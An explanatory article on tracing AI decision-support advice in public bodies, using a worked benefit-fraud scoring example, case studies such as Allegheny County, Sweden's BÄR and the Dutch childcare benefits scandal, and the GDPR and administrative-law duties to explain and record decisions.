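# Traceability of AI advice to public-sector managers who can override it

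## What does it mean to trace AI advice in a public decision?

Councils, ministries and other public bodies use software to help decide who receives welfare payments or housing, who may enter a country, and which reports about a child need a closer look. Much of this software is *decision support*, which means it advises an official, who makes the decision and may depart from the advice. The advice can be a score, a ranking, the result of coded rules, or a summary or draft letter from a language model.

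*Traceability* is the ability to reconstruct what data, model, settings and human actions produced a decision. Software engineers used the term before AI policy did. In an international standard for software development, which Azarang (2026) quotes in *From Traceability to Justifiability*, the term means how far two or more items in a project can be linked to each other, such as a requirement and the test that checks it.

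In *Outlining Traceability*, the computer scientist Joshua Kroll (2021) asks for much more: tracing a system means establishing how it worked, how people created it and for what purpose, in a way that explains why it behaves as it does. Kroll treats traceability as a means to accountability, because people can compare records of how a system was built and what it did mechanically with the goals of governance. He drew software requirements from AI principles and policy documents from around the world, matched them with the available tools, and found gaps between the two. For a benefits office, purpose is the demanding part, because a file can show that a model ran correctly on a claim without showing whether anyone should use that model to choose claims for investigation.

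### A flagged benefit claim

Take an invented council that uses a small statistical model, a logistic regression, to flag benefit claims for investigation. The model uses three facts about a claim, each counting as 1 if present and 0 if absent:

log-odds = −2.0 + 1.2 × (recent address change) + 0.9 × (late income report) + 0.6 × (corrected form)

Odds are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is not, so a probability of 0.75 means odds of 3 to 1. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. They are zero when the chance is even, positive when the thing is more likely than not, and negative when it is less likely than not. Statisticians use this scale because a model can add up contributions on it without producing a probability below 0 or above 1. Adding log-odds is the same as multiplying odds, so a recent address change multiplies the odds by about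 3.3, a late income report by about 2.5 and a corrected form by about 1.8.

A claim with none of these features has log-odds of −2.0, or a probability of about 0.12. One claim has all three, so its log-odds are −2.0 + 1.2 + 0.9 + 0.6 = 0.7, or a probability of about 0.67. This is above the council's *threshold*, the score at which the system flags a claim, which is 0.50, so the system flags the claim and sends it to a caseworker. The flag is advice to investigate, which the caseworker can decline. It does not establish that the claimant did anything wrong.

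A *factor* is a piece of information that changed the system's output in a particular case, and here there are three. Few models are as easy to read as this one, so anything lost between the data and the decision in this case can't be attributed to an opaque model.

### From source data to decision

AI advice can become hard to trace at the source data. The model receives "recent address change" as a 1, but somebody chose how many weeks count as recent. "Corrected form" might be a 1 whether the claimant corrected the form or council staff corrected their own typing error. The 1 doesn't show when the address changed or who corrected the form, so a manager can check only if the council keeps a link to the original entry.

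Being able to check the records behind AI advice can help people notice when the advice is wrong. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) examines how call workers screened reports of child maltreatment with the help of a risk score. A technical glitch miscalculated some inputs about families' past contact with child welfare services, so the workers were shown some wrong scores. They could still open the correct records in the data system, and they were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong. They had also learned to do the job before the score was introduced, so access to the records may not fully explain this.

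The next part to trace is the model, whose coefficients depend on the past cases in the training data and on the *target variable*, which is what the developers trained it to predict. The same 0.67 can mean different things depending on the target. It describes the investigators' habits if the target was whether they opened a claim, but something closer to what the council wants to know if the target was whether they found an overpayment.

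Records can also omit the exact version of the model. Azarang surveyed the documentation of 47 platforms that organisations use to release software or run AI models. None recorded by default a fingerprint computed from the whole configuration that shapes a system's behaviour (model version, instructions, tools and retrieval settings). Of the 27 platforms for running models and agents, 16 supplied version numbers by default, but behind a pointer that someone can later move to a different version. This is one independent researcher's reading of vendors' documentation, and it concerns defaults, so a careful agency could do better. Still, recording the exact system is harder for an agency that rents a language model than for the council, whose model had only three coefficients.

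The score combines the factors into one number. In this toy model, someone with the formula can recover the three facts from the score of 0.67, because only one combination produces it. With thirty factors that would usually be hopeless, so the agency would need to have stored the inputs.

The threshold then turns the score of 0.67 into "flagged". People set the threshold, perhaps based on how many claims the investigation team can handle each month. If the council raised it to 0.70, the same claim would not be flagged, even though the model had not changed. A file that records only "flagged" omits how far the score was above the threshold and why the threshold was set there.

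People tracing AI advice can easily overlook what the screen displayed. One caseworker might see "0.67" and a list of three factors, while another might see only a red banner. In practice they have received different advice from the same model, and a log of model outputs will not show this unless someone also stores what each screen displayed.

The last step is the official's decision. The caseworker may read the file, ring the claimant or remember a similar claim from last year, and then tick a box. If only the ticked box is recorded, nobody can later tell which of these things happened. Andrews (2022), in *A Trust Framework for Government Use of Artificial Intelligence*, describes government systems that produce outputs without recording the rules, data and other factors behind them, so staff must review a case by hand when someone challenges it. According to Andrews, front-line staff have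 little means of finding the rationale. Andrews does not say how many such systems exist, but the description fits the loss of information at each of these steps.

### Documentation, explanation and record

People use "traceability" for at least three things, and an agency can have any one of them without the others.

*Documentation of the system* covers its purpose, design, training data and tests. This is mainly what the Defense Innovation Board, which advised the US Department of Defense, had in mind. In its *AI Principles supporting document*, the Board asks that technical experts understand the technology and how people develop and operate it, with auditable methods, data sources and design documentation. For the council, this documentation would explain where the 1.2 for an address change came from, and it would be the same for every claimant.

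An *explanation* is an account of which factors produced the output in a single case. It is *faithful* if it names the factors that actually produced the output, not merely ones that sound plausible. The formula gives a faithful explanation of the flagged claim because anyone can read the three contributions from it.

The *record of what the official did* covers what advice the caseworker had, what else they looked at, whether they followed the advice, and why. Agencies can fail to keep this record without meaning to. In *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (2021), Cobbe, Lee and Singh use the term "unwitting opacity" for cases where the people who design and run a system do not think to record the organisational part of the process.

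Policy texts draw the boundary in different places. *Executive Order 13960*, a US order of 2020 on AI in federal agencies, asks for documentation of design, development, acquisition and use, and of the relevant inputs and outputs of particular applications, though only "as appropriate and to the extent practicable". *Key Considerations for the Responsible Development and Fielding of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reaches further and includes how users behave when they work with a system. So when a supplier promises a "traceable" product, it is worth asking which of these the promise covers. (What the law obliges an agency to explain or keep is a separate matter.)

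### Why a complete log can leave the reasons unknown

If the council logs everything: the three 1s with their source entries, the model version, the score, the threshold, a screenshot, and the caseworker's name and the time of the click, anyone can rerun the calculation and get 0.67. But if the claimant asks why a late income report should make a person worth investigating, the log contains no better answer than the coefficient of 0.9.

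Kroll (2020), in *Accountability in Computer Systems*, separates the question of what the mechanism of a decision was from whether it is the right mechanism, and gives a medical example. Researchers built a model to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, and it rated patients with asthma as lower risk. Doctors objected that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. The model rated these patients as lower risk because the hospital sent them straight to intensive care, where the extra attention improved their results. A perfect log of the model would have accurately shown asthma lowering the score, but it would not have shown the admissions rule that explained why.

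The council's 0.9 could have a similar history. If investigators in earlier years checked late reporters more often than other people, they would have found more problems among them, and a model trained on those findings would reproduce the imbalance. No one could tell from the formula alone whether this had happened or whether late reporting really does signal an incorrect claim. Cobbe and colleagues point out that problems often begin outside the model, in its purpose, in assumptions about its use or in the organisation around it. They also warn that incomplete records can lead people to blame the wrong thing. A council that kept detailed model logs but no notes on staffing or training would be prone to this mistake. Recording everything would not solve the problem, because an overseer can be overwhelmed by the volume of records.

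The official's own reasons raise a different difficulty. Kroll's handbook chapter points out that nobody demands a full causal explanation of a civil servant's thinking, and that an account in terms of neurons would be useless anyway. Bureaucracies rely on selective justifications, pitched at a level the right people can use. Tracing the human step therefore means having the caseworker's stated reasons and the evidence they had in front of them. But the caseworker may have put those reasons together afterwards, and a log of clicks cannot show whether they did.

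### Scores, rules and drafts

How far advice can be traced depends a lot on its type. The flagged claim is an example of a *score*. Tracing a *ranking* also requires keeping the whole list, because a claim's place in the queue depends on the other claims in it that day.

*Rule-based results* come from conditions that people wrote down and coded, such as a savings limit above which a claim fails. Each result should be traceable to a rule and from there to a law. Andrews notes that the code in public systems often mixes legislation with departmental policy, and the two can conflict, so a result may trace back to a policy that no statute supports. Andrews still prefers rules to machine learning, partly on the grounds that machine-learned systems give different outputs for the same inputs. That is not true of the council's model, which returns 0.67 for those three 1s every time until somebody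 changes the coefficients. I think the better argument for rules is probably that an official can cite a rule as authority for a decision, whereas a coefficient is based only on past data.

*Language-model summaries and drafts* depend on the instructions, the documents the system retrieved, its settings and usually some chance in the choice of words, rather than on a short formula. People can also lose track of where the text came from. In *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), an interview study, one participant called the lack of traceability a "significant issue" in his organisation, where users copied AI-generated text into their work with no trace of its origin. This is one person's account, but the same could happen in a benefits office, where a pasted summary can look like the caseworker's own notes. If the summary leaves out the claimant's reason for reporting income late,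 it can bias the decision without making a recommendation.

Some language-model systems act as agents, searching files and calling other software before they draft. *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (2026), a study of one such agent, argues that tracing them requires a structured record of inputs, intermediate decisions, memory use and tool calls. Even this record may not show which step mattered. In *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, Mahale (2026) constructed an artificial chain of four steps: a retrieval that decides most of the outcome, a later step that usually acts on what the retrieval returned, and two idle steps that don't affect the result. A natural test of a step's influence is to rerun it and everything after it, then measure how much the outcome changes on average. On every run, this test gave the idle opening step exactly the same value as the decisive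 retrieval, because rerunning the opening step also reruns the retrieval, which may then return something different.

Keeping the later random draws the same as in the original run gave the idle steps a value of zero. But the decisive retrieval also got zero in about one run in ten, when its direct and indirect effects cancelled out. Mahale's paper is a draft about a toy structure and contains no evidence about deployed systems. It shows that a complete, ordered list of steps can fail to identify the cause, and that an investigator may also need the original random draws.

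### The caseworker and the manager

An *override* is an official's decision to depart from the system's advice. A *correct override* replaces wrong advice with a right decision, and a *mistaken override* replaces right advice with a wrong one. A caseworker who reads the flagged claim, concludes that all three factors have innocent causes and declines to investigate has overridden the advice. Whether the override is correct depends on facts about the claimant that were not in the model's input.

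The opposite danger is *automation bias*, relying on a system's output even when other evidence contradicts it. *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* contrasts it with algorithm aversion, in which people trust a system too little because they have seen it make mistakes. It also describes commission errors, in which someone acts on a wrong recommendation without considering contradictory information. A bare log doesn't show whether a caseworker who agreed with the system checked the evidence first.

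A manager, by contrast, may sign decisions without having read the claims, and also sets the threshold, decides how many minutes a caseworker gets per claim, and supervises the pattern of overrides. One caseworker may rarely override the advice while another overrides it half the time, and the manager can't interpret either rate without knowing what kinds of claims each of them handles. A caseworker working on a single claim needs the three factors and the evidence behind them, while the manager needs to know how those factors and the overrides are distributed across hundreds of claims, and how the 0.50 threshold affects the workload and the people whose claims it flags.

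These roles also affect who has to answer for a bad decision. Loi and Spielkamp (2021), in *Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations*, imagine a personnel officer who rates job applicants with software. She is poorly trained, short of time and strongly encouraged by her managers to use the tool, so she relies on it in every case, including those it does not suit. Even if she gives her reasons truthfully, they will be inadequate because she does not know the tool's limits. Loi and Spielkamp place part of the responsibility with the management that chose the training, incentives and deadlines. If the public can demand answers only from the end user, they argue, the others stay unaccountable. For the flagged claim, the trail has to identify whoever chose 0.50 and set the caseworker's time limit, as well as the caseworker who clicked.

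## What does a manager need to know before following or overriding the advice?

The flagged claim has now reached a manager, who can send it to the investigators or let the payments continue. She needs to recognise when 0.67 is the wrong score for this claimant and when her own objection to the score is a poor one, but she doesn't need to be able to rebuild the model. Eight pieces of information help with this, and each prevents a different mistake.

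### The data and the prediction

The manager needs to see each input value with its source and date. Otherwise she can't catch advice based on wrong or outdated data, such as somebody else's move or a move from three years ago.

The manager also needs to know the *target variable*, which is the outcome the score predicts, because people easily read a score as the answer to whatever question they are deciding. Child protection staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, use the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which gives each report of possible maltreatment a score from 1 to 20. According to Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024), the tool estimates the probability of safety problems serious enough for a judge to order the child's removal from home within two years. The staff, however, have to decide whether to investigate the report. A child who is unlikely to be removed from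 home may still need help, so a low score is weak evidence that a report is harmless.

The Swedish Public Employment Service has a similar gap between prediction and decision. Its neural network, BÄR, estimates a jobseeker's chance of finding work within six months, and caseworkers use the result to decide who joins a support programme called Prepare and Match. Berman, de Fine Licht and Carlsson (2024) point out in *Trustworthy AI in the public sector* that even an accurate estimate of someone's need for support doesn't show that this programme would help them, and another kind of support might help more.

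### Weights, missing facts and error rates

An official who knows the *direction and size of each factor's effect* can decide which facts to check first. Swedish caseworkers see a ranked list of ten factors that shows neither. "City of residence" might be on the list because it raised the person's estimated chances or because it lowered them. The software also puts length of unemployment first on every list, whatever its effect in that case.

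The council's formula is more useful. Its threshold of 0.50 corresponds to log-odds of zero, so the flagged claim is 0.7 above it. If the corrected form turned out to be an error, the log-odds would fall by 0.6 and the claim would stay flagged, at 0.52. An error in either of the other two factors would remove the flag. A caseworker with ten minutes should therefore start with the address and the income report. (For models without a readable formula, attribution methods estimate such effects.)

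An official who doesn't know *what the system had no data on* may assume that the score already reflects everything in the file. The council's model, for example, has no data on why the claimant reported income late. It is harder to say whether a missing fact would have improved the prediction, and Berman and colleagues report mixed results. When the Danish employment service trained a model on administrative records and jobseekers' own answers, the most predictive factor was how long the jobseekers expected to be out of work. When the Swedish agency added caseworkers' ratings of motivation, social competence and work competence to a simple model, its predictions did not improve. An official's general impression of a person may add little to a score, even where asking that person a question would improve it a lot.

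An official needs to know the *error rate for cases like this one* to avoid relying on an average that doesn't apply. The Swedish agency counted a recommendation as correct if a person BÄR judged not to need support had found work six months later, or if a person it judged to need support had not. On this measure, BÄR was right 68% of the time, against 57% for a random baseline. A system that judged everyone to need support would have scored 82%.

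| Group | Accuracy | Random baseline | Share of those who found work whom BÄR had judged to need support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young jobseekers | 56% | 44% | about 19% |
| Jobseekers with disabilities | 81% | 80% | about 79% |

For people with disabilities, BÄR hardly beat the random baseline, and it judged that most of those who later found work needed support. A caseworker who saw only the accuracy column would trust it more for this group, but caseworkers see none of these numbers when they use the system. Berman and colleagues estimated the last column from other published figures because the agency had not saved the original data.

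### The threshold, the version and the law

If officials don't know the *threshold and who set it*, they can mistake a budget decision for a fact about a person. The Swedish agency adjusts its thresholds to fit its resources and participant targets. Berman and colleagues give the example of two long-term unemployed people with estimated job chances of 5% and 45%. BÄR would classify both as too far from the job market for the programme, although the person at 45% came close to qualifying. The agency also randomly reverses some recommendations near a threshold to study what the programme achieves. A caseworker who doesn't know this could look for an explanation in the person's circumstances when there is none.

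The distance from the threshold also shows how much contrary evidence an override needs. If the model's probabilities are accurate, the odds against the claimant at 0.67 are about 2 to 1. To make the odds even, new evidence has to be at least twice as likely to turn up if the claim is correct as if it is incorrect. At 0.95, it has to be at least 19 times as likely. A red banner looks the same in both cases, although a letter from an employer could be enough in the first and far from enough in the second.

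The *model version* matters because officials learn habits from older versions. *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues, 2022) reports that Allegheny County added broad types of allegation to its score in 2018, after workers asked for this. A call screener who had learned to adjust the score for the allegation herself, and who missed the announcement, would have counted the allegation twice from then on.

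Finally, the manager has to know *whether the law allows each factor to count*. Otherwise she may sign a discriminatory decision without realising it. A factor's name doesn't always show whether it is lawful. BÄR uses data about the jobseeker's postal area, including levels of citizenship there, so a factor about a neighbourhood can partly stand in for nationality. Managers can't work this out while handling a queue of claims, so the agency's lawyers need to review every factor before staff use the system and tell the managers what they concluded.

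### Good and bad grounds for an override

The simplest good reason to override advice is that it rests on wrong data. Kawakami and colleagues describe a family whose score seemed high mainly because the inputs wrongly included the child's father. The call screener knew he was in jail and had no contact with the child. Since there was no other sign of immediate danger, the workers overrode the score.

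Relevant facts that the system lacked can justify an override in either direction. In another Allegheny case, the score was low, but the caller described worrying details about a relative who was visiting the child. The system had no record of the visit, and the workers decided to investigate. Some families had high scores because people had reported them several times, but call screeners concluded from phone conversations that separated parents were reporting each other out of spite. The score included the number of reports but not the reason for them. The study relied on observation and interviews, so it can't establish which of these overrides were correct.

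The example of the visiting relative also shows a weakness in the council's arrangement. If the system sends only flagged claims to caseworkers, nobody can override a low score.

A manager has good reason to override the advice when a case falls outside the system's intended use, even if every input is accurate. Suppose the council trained its model on employees, who report their income monthly, and the claimant is a self-employed plumber whose accounts are ready once a year. "Late" means something different for him, so the model's output of 0.9 is weak evidence about his claim.

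A manager also has good reason to override advice that relies on an impermissible factor, but overriding it is not enough. The same factor has changed other claimants' scores, so the manager has to report the factor to someone who can remove it from the model.

Bad reasons for overriding the advice can sound as professional as good ones. A manager may believe that the model gives too little weight to late reporting. If she has evidence for this, it applies to every late reporter, and the council should change the model instead of treating one claimant more harshly. A shortage of investigators this week is a reason to raise the threshold for everyone, rather than to override the advice on one claim. An error on a different claim last month matters only if the same fault could affect this one. Nervousness on the phone is also a poor reason, because the claimant may just be nervous about calls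 from the council.

### The wrong address

The caseworker opens the source entry for the address change and finds that it belongs to another person with the same name and year of birth. The council's record-matching software had attached that person's move to this claim. Without the address change, the calculation is:

log-odds = −2.0 + 0.9 + 0.6 = −0.5

This gives odds of about 0.61 to 1, or a probability of 0.38. That is below the threshold of 0.50, so the claim is no longer flagged.

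If the manager can correct the input and run the model again, she has nothing to override, because the new advice is not to investigate. Many officials can't edit the data and have to override the old score instead. If the manager can't either, she should give the matching error as her reason. If she writes only "not suspicious", nobody will repair the link between the two people, and the same move may trigger another flag next month.

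### Counting the late income report twice

The manager is still uneasy after seeing the corrected score. She thinks perhaps the investigators should look at the case anyway, because the claimant did report income late and people who do that are often hiding something.

But the score of 0.38 already includes the late report. If she gives it as much weight again as the model did, she adds another 0.9:

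log-odds = −0.5 + 0.9 = 0.4

The probability rises to 0.60 and the claim is back above the threshold, although nobody has learned anything new about it. Probability theory shows why this is a mistake. When new evidence arrives, the correct update is:

new log-odds = old log-odds + ln(*p* / *q*)

Here *p* is the probability of finding that evidence if the claim is incorrect, and *q* is the probability of finding it if the claim is correct, both given everything already in the score. If the late report is already in the score, it is certain in both cases, so *p* and *q* are both 1. The logarithm of 1 is 0, so the score should not change.

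The model records a 1 whether the income report was three days late or seven months late, so the length of the delay is new information and could raise or lower the probability. A letter from the employer confirming a payroll failure is also new information.

Some facts overlap only partly with the score. Suppose the claimant changed jobs in the spring. The model has no input for this, but people who change jobs probably report income late more often, so the 0.9 already partly reflects the job change. No official will calculate the overlap, but it helps to ask what a fact adds to the three factors already in the score. A manager can do this only if she knows what those factors are.

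### What officials say they need

Many officials don't know how the tool advising them works. Kawakami and colleagues spent about 37.5 hours observing and interviewing nine call screeners and four supervisors in Allegheny County. The tool had been in use for about five years and drew on hundreds of variables, yet most of the workers knew very little about how it worked or what data it used. It showed them a number, or a message that they had to screen the report in or out. One call screener asked whether the interviewer knew which factors the tool used.

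The workers tried to learn on their own how the system behaved. They guessed scores in advance, almost as a betting game, and discussed surprising ones with each other. A supervisor described the staff puzzling over a score of 19 when nothing in the allegations seemed to justify it. The score mattered because a supervisor has to go through a special override process to screen out a report that scores 18 or more. One call screener wanted to remove items from the calculation to see what score the family would get without them.

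The county published documentation about the tool for the public but gave its own workers little information, because the tool's designers and administrators feared that workers would manipulate the inputs to get the score they wanted. The worry has some basis, since call screeners choose the type of allegation, which affects the score. But an agency could address it by controlling only the few inputs that staff can edit. It could show the factors after the official has entered the data, and log any later change. If all the factors are secret, officials lack the information they need to notice a jailed father among the inputs.

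Berman and colleagues interviewed 15 people at the Swedish employment service in 2021, about half of them caseworkers and the rest in managerial or strategic posts. They also studied internal documents, but the agency refused them access to the model, partly because it feared people would manipulate the inputs. A caseworker and a strategist each called the system a "black box". The strategist said staff could try to tell a jobseeker which parameters went into the model, but not why it had reached its decision in a particular case.

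The agency had also written an internal document with examples of how the model worked, such as that a lower level of education puts a person somewhat further from the job market. Unlike the ranked list, these examples show the direction of an effect. Berman and colleagues take the document's existence as a sign that the list did not satisfy caseworkers. The agency's guidelines tell caseworkers to follow the recommendation in most cases, and a caseworker who wants to override a negative one must contact a special working group. The caseworker has to argue for the override without knowing how many percentage points below the threshold the jobseeker fell, which could be one or forty.

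People in different jobs want to know different things about a model. For the master's thesis *Elucidating a 'black-box' transcends explaining the algorithm*, Rajiv (2023) interviewed 16 managers, data scientists and subject specialists at two Dutch national agencies. Four of the five managers did not think it very important to know exactly how a model worked. They were more interested in its impact, its possible bias and the origin of its data. The four specialists, who all worked at the same agency, wanted evidence that the model worked and an overview of its inputs and outputs. One compared the model to a car, which a person can use without understanding it, but added that it was necessary to know what data the model received.

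More detail did not always help the specialists. Data scientists at that agency had built a dashboard showing how much each factor contributed to a prediction. They thought a scatter plot was an obvious thing to include, but found that the specialists could not understand it. One data scientist suspected that additional information mostly gave people more ways to confirm what they already believed. The specialists all warned against information overload, and one, when asked what further information was needed, asked for no more.

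An official doesn't need all eight items on the screen for every claim, although the objection to a list of eight is fair. The input values, their effects and the distance from the threshold differ from claim to claim, so they belong next to the score. The target variable, the missing data, the error rates, the version and the legal position of each factor rarely change, so staff can learn them in training, as long as someone tells them about any changes.

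Some officials must also explain the advice to the person it affects. The closest evidence comes from private companies. For *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) interviewed 16 workers in the United States, including five in finance who had to tell customers about an automated system's loan decisions. These five had less power than a benefits manager, because the system made the decision. They wanted to know which factors had led to a refusal and what the customer could change to get a different result. One loan officer recalled two friends in very similar situations, one approved and one refused, and could only apologize.

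Some of the finance workers also wanted a way to record circumstances that the system had missed, such as a bankruptcy that followed a medical emergency or a natural disaster. A radiologist among the 16 wanted a warning whenever the quality of a scan, or a mismatch with the training data, made the system more likely to err on cases like the one at hand.

These are small studies of what people say they want. Whether officials make better decisions when they get it is a question for experiments.

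### The Dutch childcare benefits case

Dutch officials reviewed high risk scores with almost none of this information. In 2013 the tax authorities, which ran the childcare benefits scheme, introduced a "risk classification model" to find applications that might be incorrect or fraudulent. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reconstructs how the model worked, drawing largely on parliamentary documents and an investigation the Dutch Data Protection Authority published in July 2020.

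The model used several dozen risk factors and gave an application points for each one it met. One factor was Dutch citizenship, and applicants without it received higher risk scores. The system approved low-risk applications automatically, while civil servants reviewed the high-risk ones by hand. According to Amnesty International, these civil servants had no access to the information behind a score. They knew that an application was high-risk but not why, so they couldn't check the inputs, avoid counting a factor twice or notice that nationality had raised the score. The model also included a self-learning algorithm, which changed how it worked over time without anyone programming the changes, so a reviewer who had worked out how it scored applications could not have relied on that knowledge for long.

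The reviewers could label a parent a fraudster for any error, however minor. A missing signature on a childcare contract was enough for the authorities to reclaim all the benefits a family had received and stop future payments. If a parent with this label had to repay more than €3,000 in total, the authorities assumed deliberate intent or gross negligence without checking, and the parent lost the right to repay in instalments. Amnesty also describes pressure from above, because the tax authorities had to recover enough money from alleged fraudsters to cover the cost of finding them. When parents asked what was wrong with their applications, they often got no answer.

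In December 2020 a parliamentary committee called the injustice unprecedented, and the Dutch cabinet resigned the following month. By mid-2021, 42,000 parents and caregivers had come forward as victims. The cabinet admitted that the tax authorities had been more likely to investigate people with a foreign or second nationality. The wider practice of data-driven fraud profiling is still in dispute. NL Times (2026) reported in May that a commission had urged a halt to it because of the risk of discrimination.

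A list of factors on the reviewers' screens might have exposed the use of nationality much earlier, since any reviewer could have seen "Dutch citizenship: no" next to the points it added. But it would not necessarily have prevented the scandal. Amnesty itself calls the model a small part of the scandal, alongside harsh rules, rigid interpretations of the law and officials who ignored warnings. A reviewer who knew every factor and its weight would still have worked under rules that let the authorities take back a family's entire benefit over a missing signature.

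## What do administrative and data protection law require public bodies to explain and record?

Dutch authorities already had a legal duty to give reasons for their decisions when parents asked what was wrong with their childcare benefit applications and got no answer. That duty comes from administrative law, which governs how public bodies use their powers, and it applies whether or not a computer helped make the decision. Data protection law, which governs how organisations handle information about people, adds rights concerning automated decisions. Lawmakers wrote both mainly to protect citizens, so working out what these laws require officials to know takes some inference.

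### The ordinary duties of an official

Many countries require a public body to *give reasons*, at least when it refuses or withdraws something. English law has no general duty to do so, but Parliament imposes one for many decisions, and judges have required reasons for others where fairness demands them. A score can't serve as the reason, because a claimant can't rebut a statistic about other people. If the council stopped a benefit because "the system gave 0.67", it would be describing past claims that shared three features with this one. The letter has to give facts about this claim and the rule that makes them matter, for example that the claimant reported March wages in May and the regulations allow one month.

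The duty to give reasons often does not cover the flag itself, because a decision to investigate a claim does not decide the claim. In *FTC v. Standard Oil Company of California* (1980), the US Supreme Court held that a company could not challenge in court an agency's decision to begin proceedings against it, even though defending them would be expensive. Claimants may therefore never receive reasons for the step the model influenced most.

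A public body must also weigh the considerations that the law makes relevant, and only those. An official can break this rule unknowingly by relying on a score that counts something the benefit rules treat as irrelevant, such as marital status, or by treating the score as complete and ignoring a relevant letter in the file.

An official who holds a discretionary power must exercise it personally. English courts let a public body adopt a general policy as long as it stays willing to listen to anyone with something new to say, a principle the House of Lords set out in *British Oxygen v Minister of Technology* (1971). The council could therefore tell its caseworkers that it normally investigates claims above 0.50, but could not order them to investigate every such claim whatever the claimant says.

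In the Australian case *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), a tax officer entered some information into a template, and the computer produced a letter that appeared to waive the interest on a taxpayer's debt. Most of the judges held that the letter was not a decision because nobody had gone through the mental process of reaching one, and the taxpayer lost. If an agency sends out language-model drafts that no official has considered, either the agency or the recipient might argue that they are not decisions.

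Finally, a public body must *keep a record that a court can review*. In the United States, federal judges normally review an agency's decision on the record the agency had before it. Since *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), they may uphold the decision only on the grounds the agency relied on at the time. If an agency discards the inputs and later runs the claim through its current model, it explains a different calculation. An attribution that a data scientist produces for the hearing may faithfully explain the score, but it can't show why the official acted if the official never saw it.

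### When a human decision falls outside the GDPR's rules

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. When an official uses a score but makes the real decision, neither the article nor the extra information rights attached to it apply. Public bodies therefore have a legal as well as a practical reason to give someone the power to override the score.

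Guidelines that Europe's data protection authorities adopted in 2017 and revised in 2018 ask for meaningful oversight by someone who has the authority and competence to change the decision and who considers all the relevant data. The power to change a decision is therefore not enough by itself. A caseworker who sees only a red banner and has two minutes for each claim would struggle to provide that oversight.

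The Court of Justice of the European Union narrowed this loophole further in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). The case is better known as SCHUFA, after a private German company that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender refused a loan to a woman, whom the court calls OQ, after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what information it held on her. The company told her the score and described its methods in broad terms, but refused to name the elements of the calculation or their weights, which it considered trade secrets. It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

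The Court of Justice held that where a bank "draws strongly" on a score, producing that score is itself an automated decision under Article 22. It read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a probability, and rejected SCHUFA's argument that the score was only preparation and the bank took the decision. Nobody disputed that the calculation was automated profiling. As for the score's effect, the German court had found that a low score led to a refusal "in almost all cases".

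The Court of Justice was also worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as the automated decision, OQ could not demand an explanation from SCHUFA. The bank could not give her one either, because banks generally don't know how SCHUFA calculates its scores. A public body that buys scores from a supplier could put a claimant in the same position.

The ruling's implications are less clear for a council that runs its own model. The council holds the formula, so the claimant can ask the council about it, and the argument about a gap between two organisations loses much of its force. But the court's reading of "decision" doesn't depend on the scorer and the decider being different bodies. The outcome rested on a factual finding about how the banks behaved, according to an analysis on the legal scholarship site Verfassungsblog (2023). By the same logic, a council can't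 settle the question by writing "the caseworker decides" into its procedures, and a court would want to know what caseworkers do with the flags.

Suppose caseworkers send 97 of every 100 flagged claims to the investigators. That looks like "almost all cases", but it doesn't show whether they are deferring to the flag, because caseworkers who check every file carefully might agree that often with a good model. It would be more revealing to hide the flag on some of these files and see whether caseworkers still chose to investigate. If they didn't, that would suggest the flag had led them to refer the claims.

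The flag must also affect the claimant significantly. A quick look at the file by a caseworker probably isn't a significant effect, but one is much easier to show if the council suspends payments during an investigation.

If Article 22 does apply, the Court of Justice treats it as a prohibition, even if the person affected never invokes it. The exceptions are explicit consent, necessity for a contract, and authorisation by EU or national law. A benefits office would normally need the last of these. The GDPR's preamble mentions fraud and tax-evasion monitoring as a purpose the law may authorise, but the law must also protect the people affected. According to the court, they must at least have the right to obtain human intervention, give their view and challenge the decision. The authority must also use appropriate statistical methods and keep the risk of error low. A council that loses the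 argument about the caseworker's role may therefore still be acting lawfully, but only if a statute permits what it does.

### The right to an explanation

The GDPR entitles a person who faces an automated decision to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice of the European Union explained this phrase in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile operator had refused a woman, CK, a phone contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her as not creditworthy enough.

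CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the company to explain. The company challenged the order in court, arguing that a trade secret protected it from saying more, and lost in 2019. CK then asked the city of Vienna to enforce the judgment. The city refused, saying the company had done enough, although the company had told her nothing new since the judgment.

The company had told CK little. It said it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", and it sent her a score that suggested her credit standing was very good. An Austrian administrative court saw clear signs that this was untrue, since the assessment behind the refusal had found the opposite. The court appointed an expert, who said CK needed her personal data, the mathematical formula, the value the company had assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different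 data received the same value. The company would also have to list scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the information it gave her.

The Court of Justice did not adopt this list. It held that CK had a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, because its main purpose is to let people express their view and contest the decision. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step is not concise and intelligible enough to meet this requirement. A company must explain its system even if the system is complex.

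The words "actually applied" mean that the explanation must be faithful to the calculation used, so a plausible account of a simpler one is not enough. The Court of Justice also said that if the company told CK one score and used another, it must explain the profiling it actually used and how the scores came to differ.

The Court of Justice was more cautious about counterfactual explanations, which state what change in the inputs would have changed the output. It wrote that the Austrian court "could" find it sufficient to tell CK to what extent different personal data would have led to a different result. A counterfactual can therefore be an acceptable explanation for profiling like this, but national courts judge whether it is enough in a particular case. A separate part of the right of access lets people see their personal data and check that it is correct.

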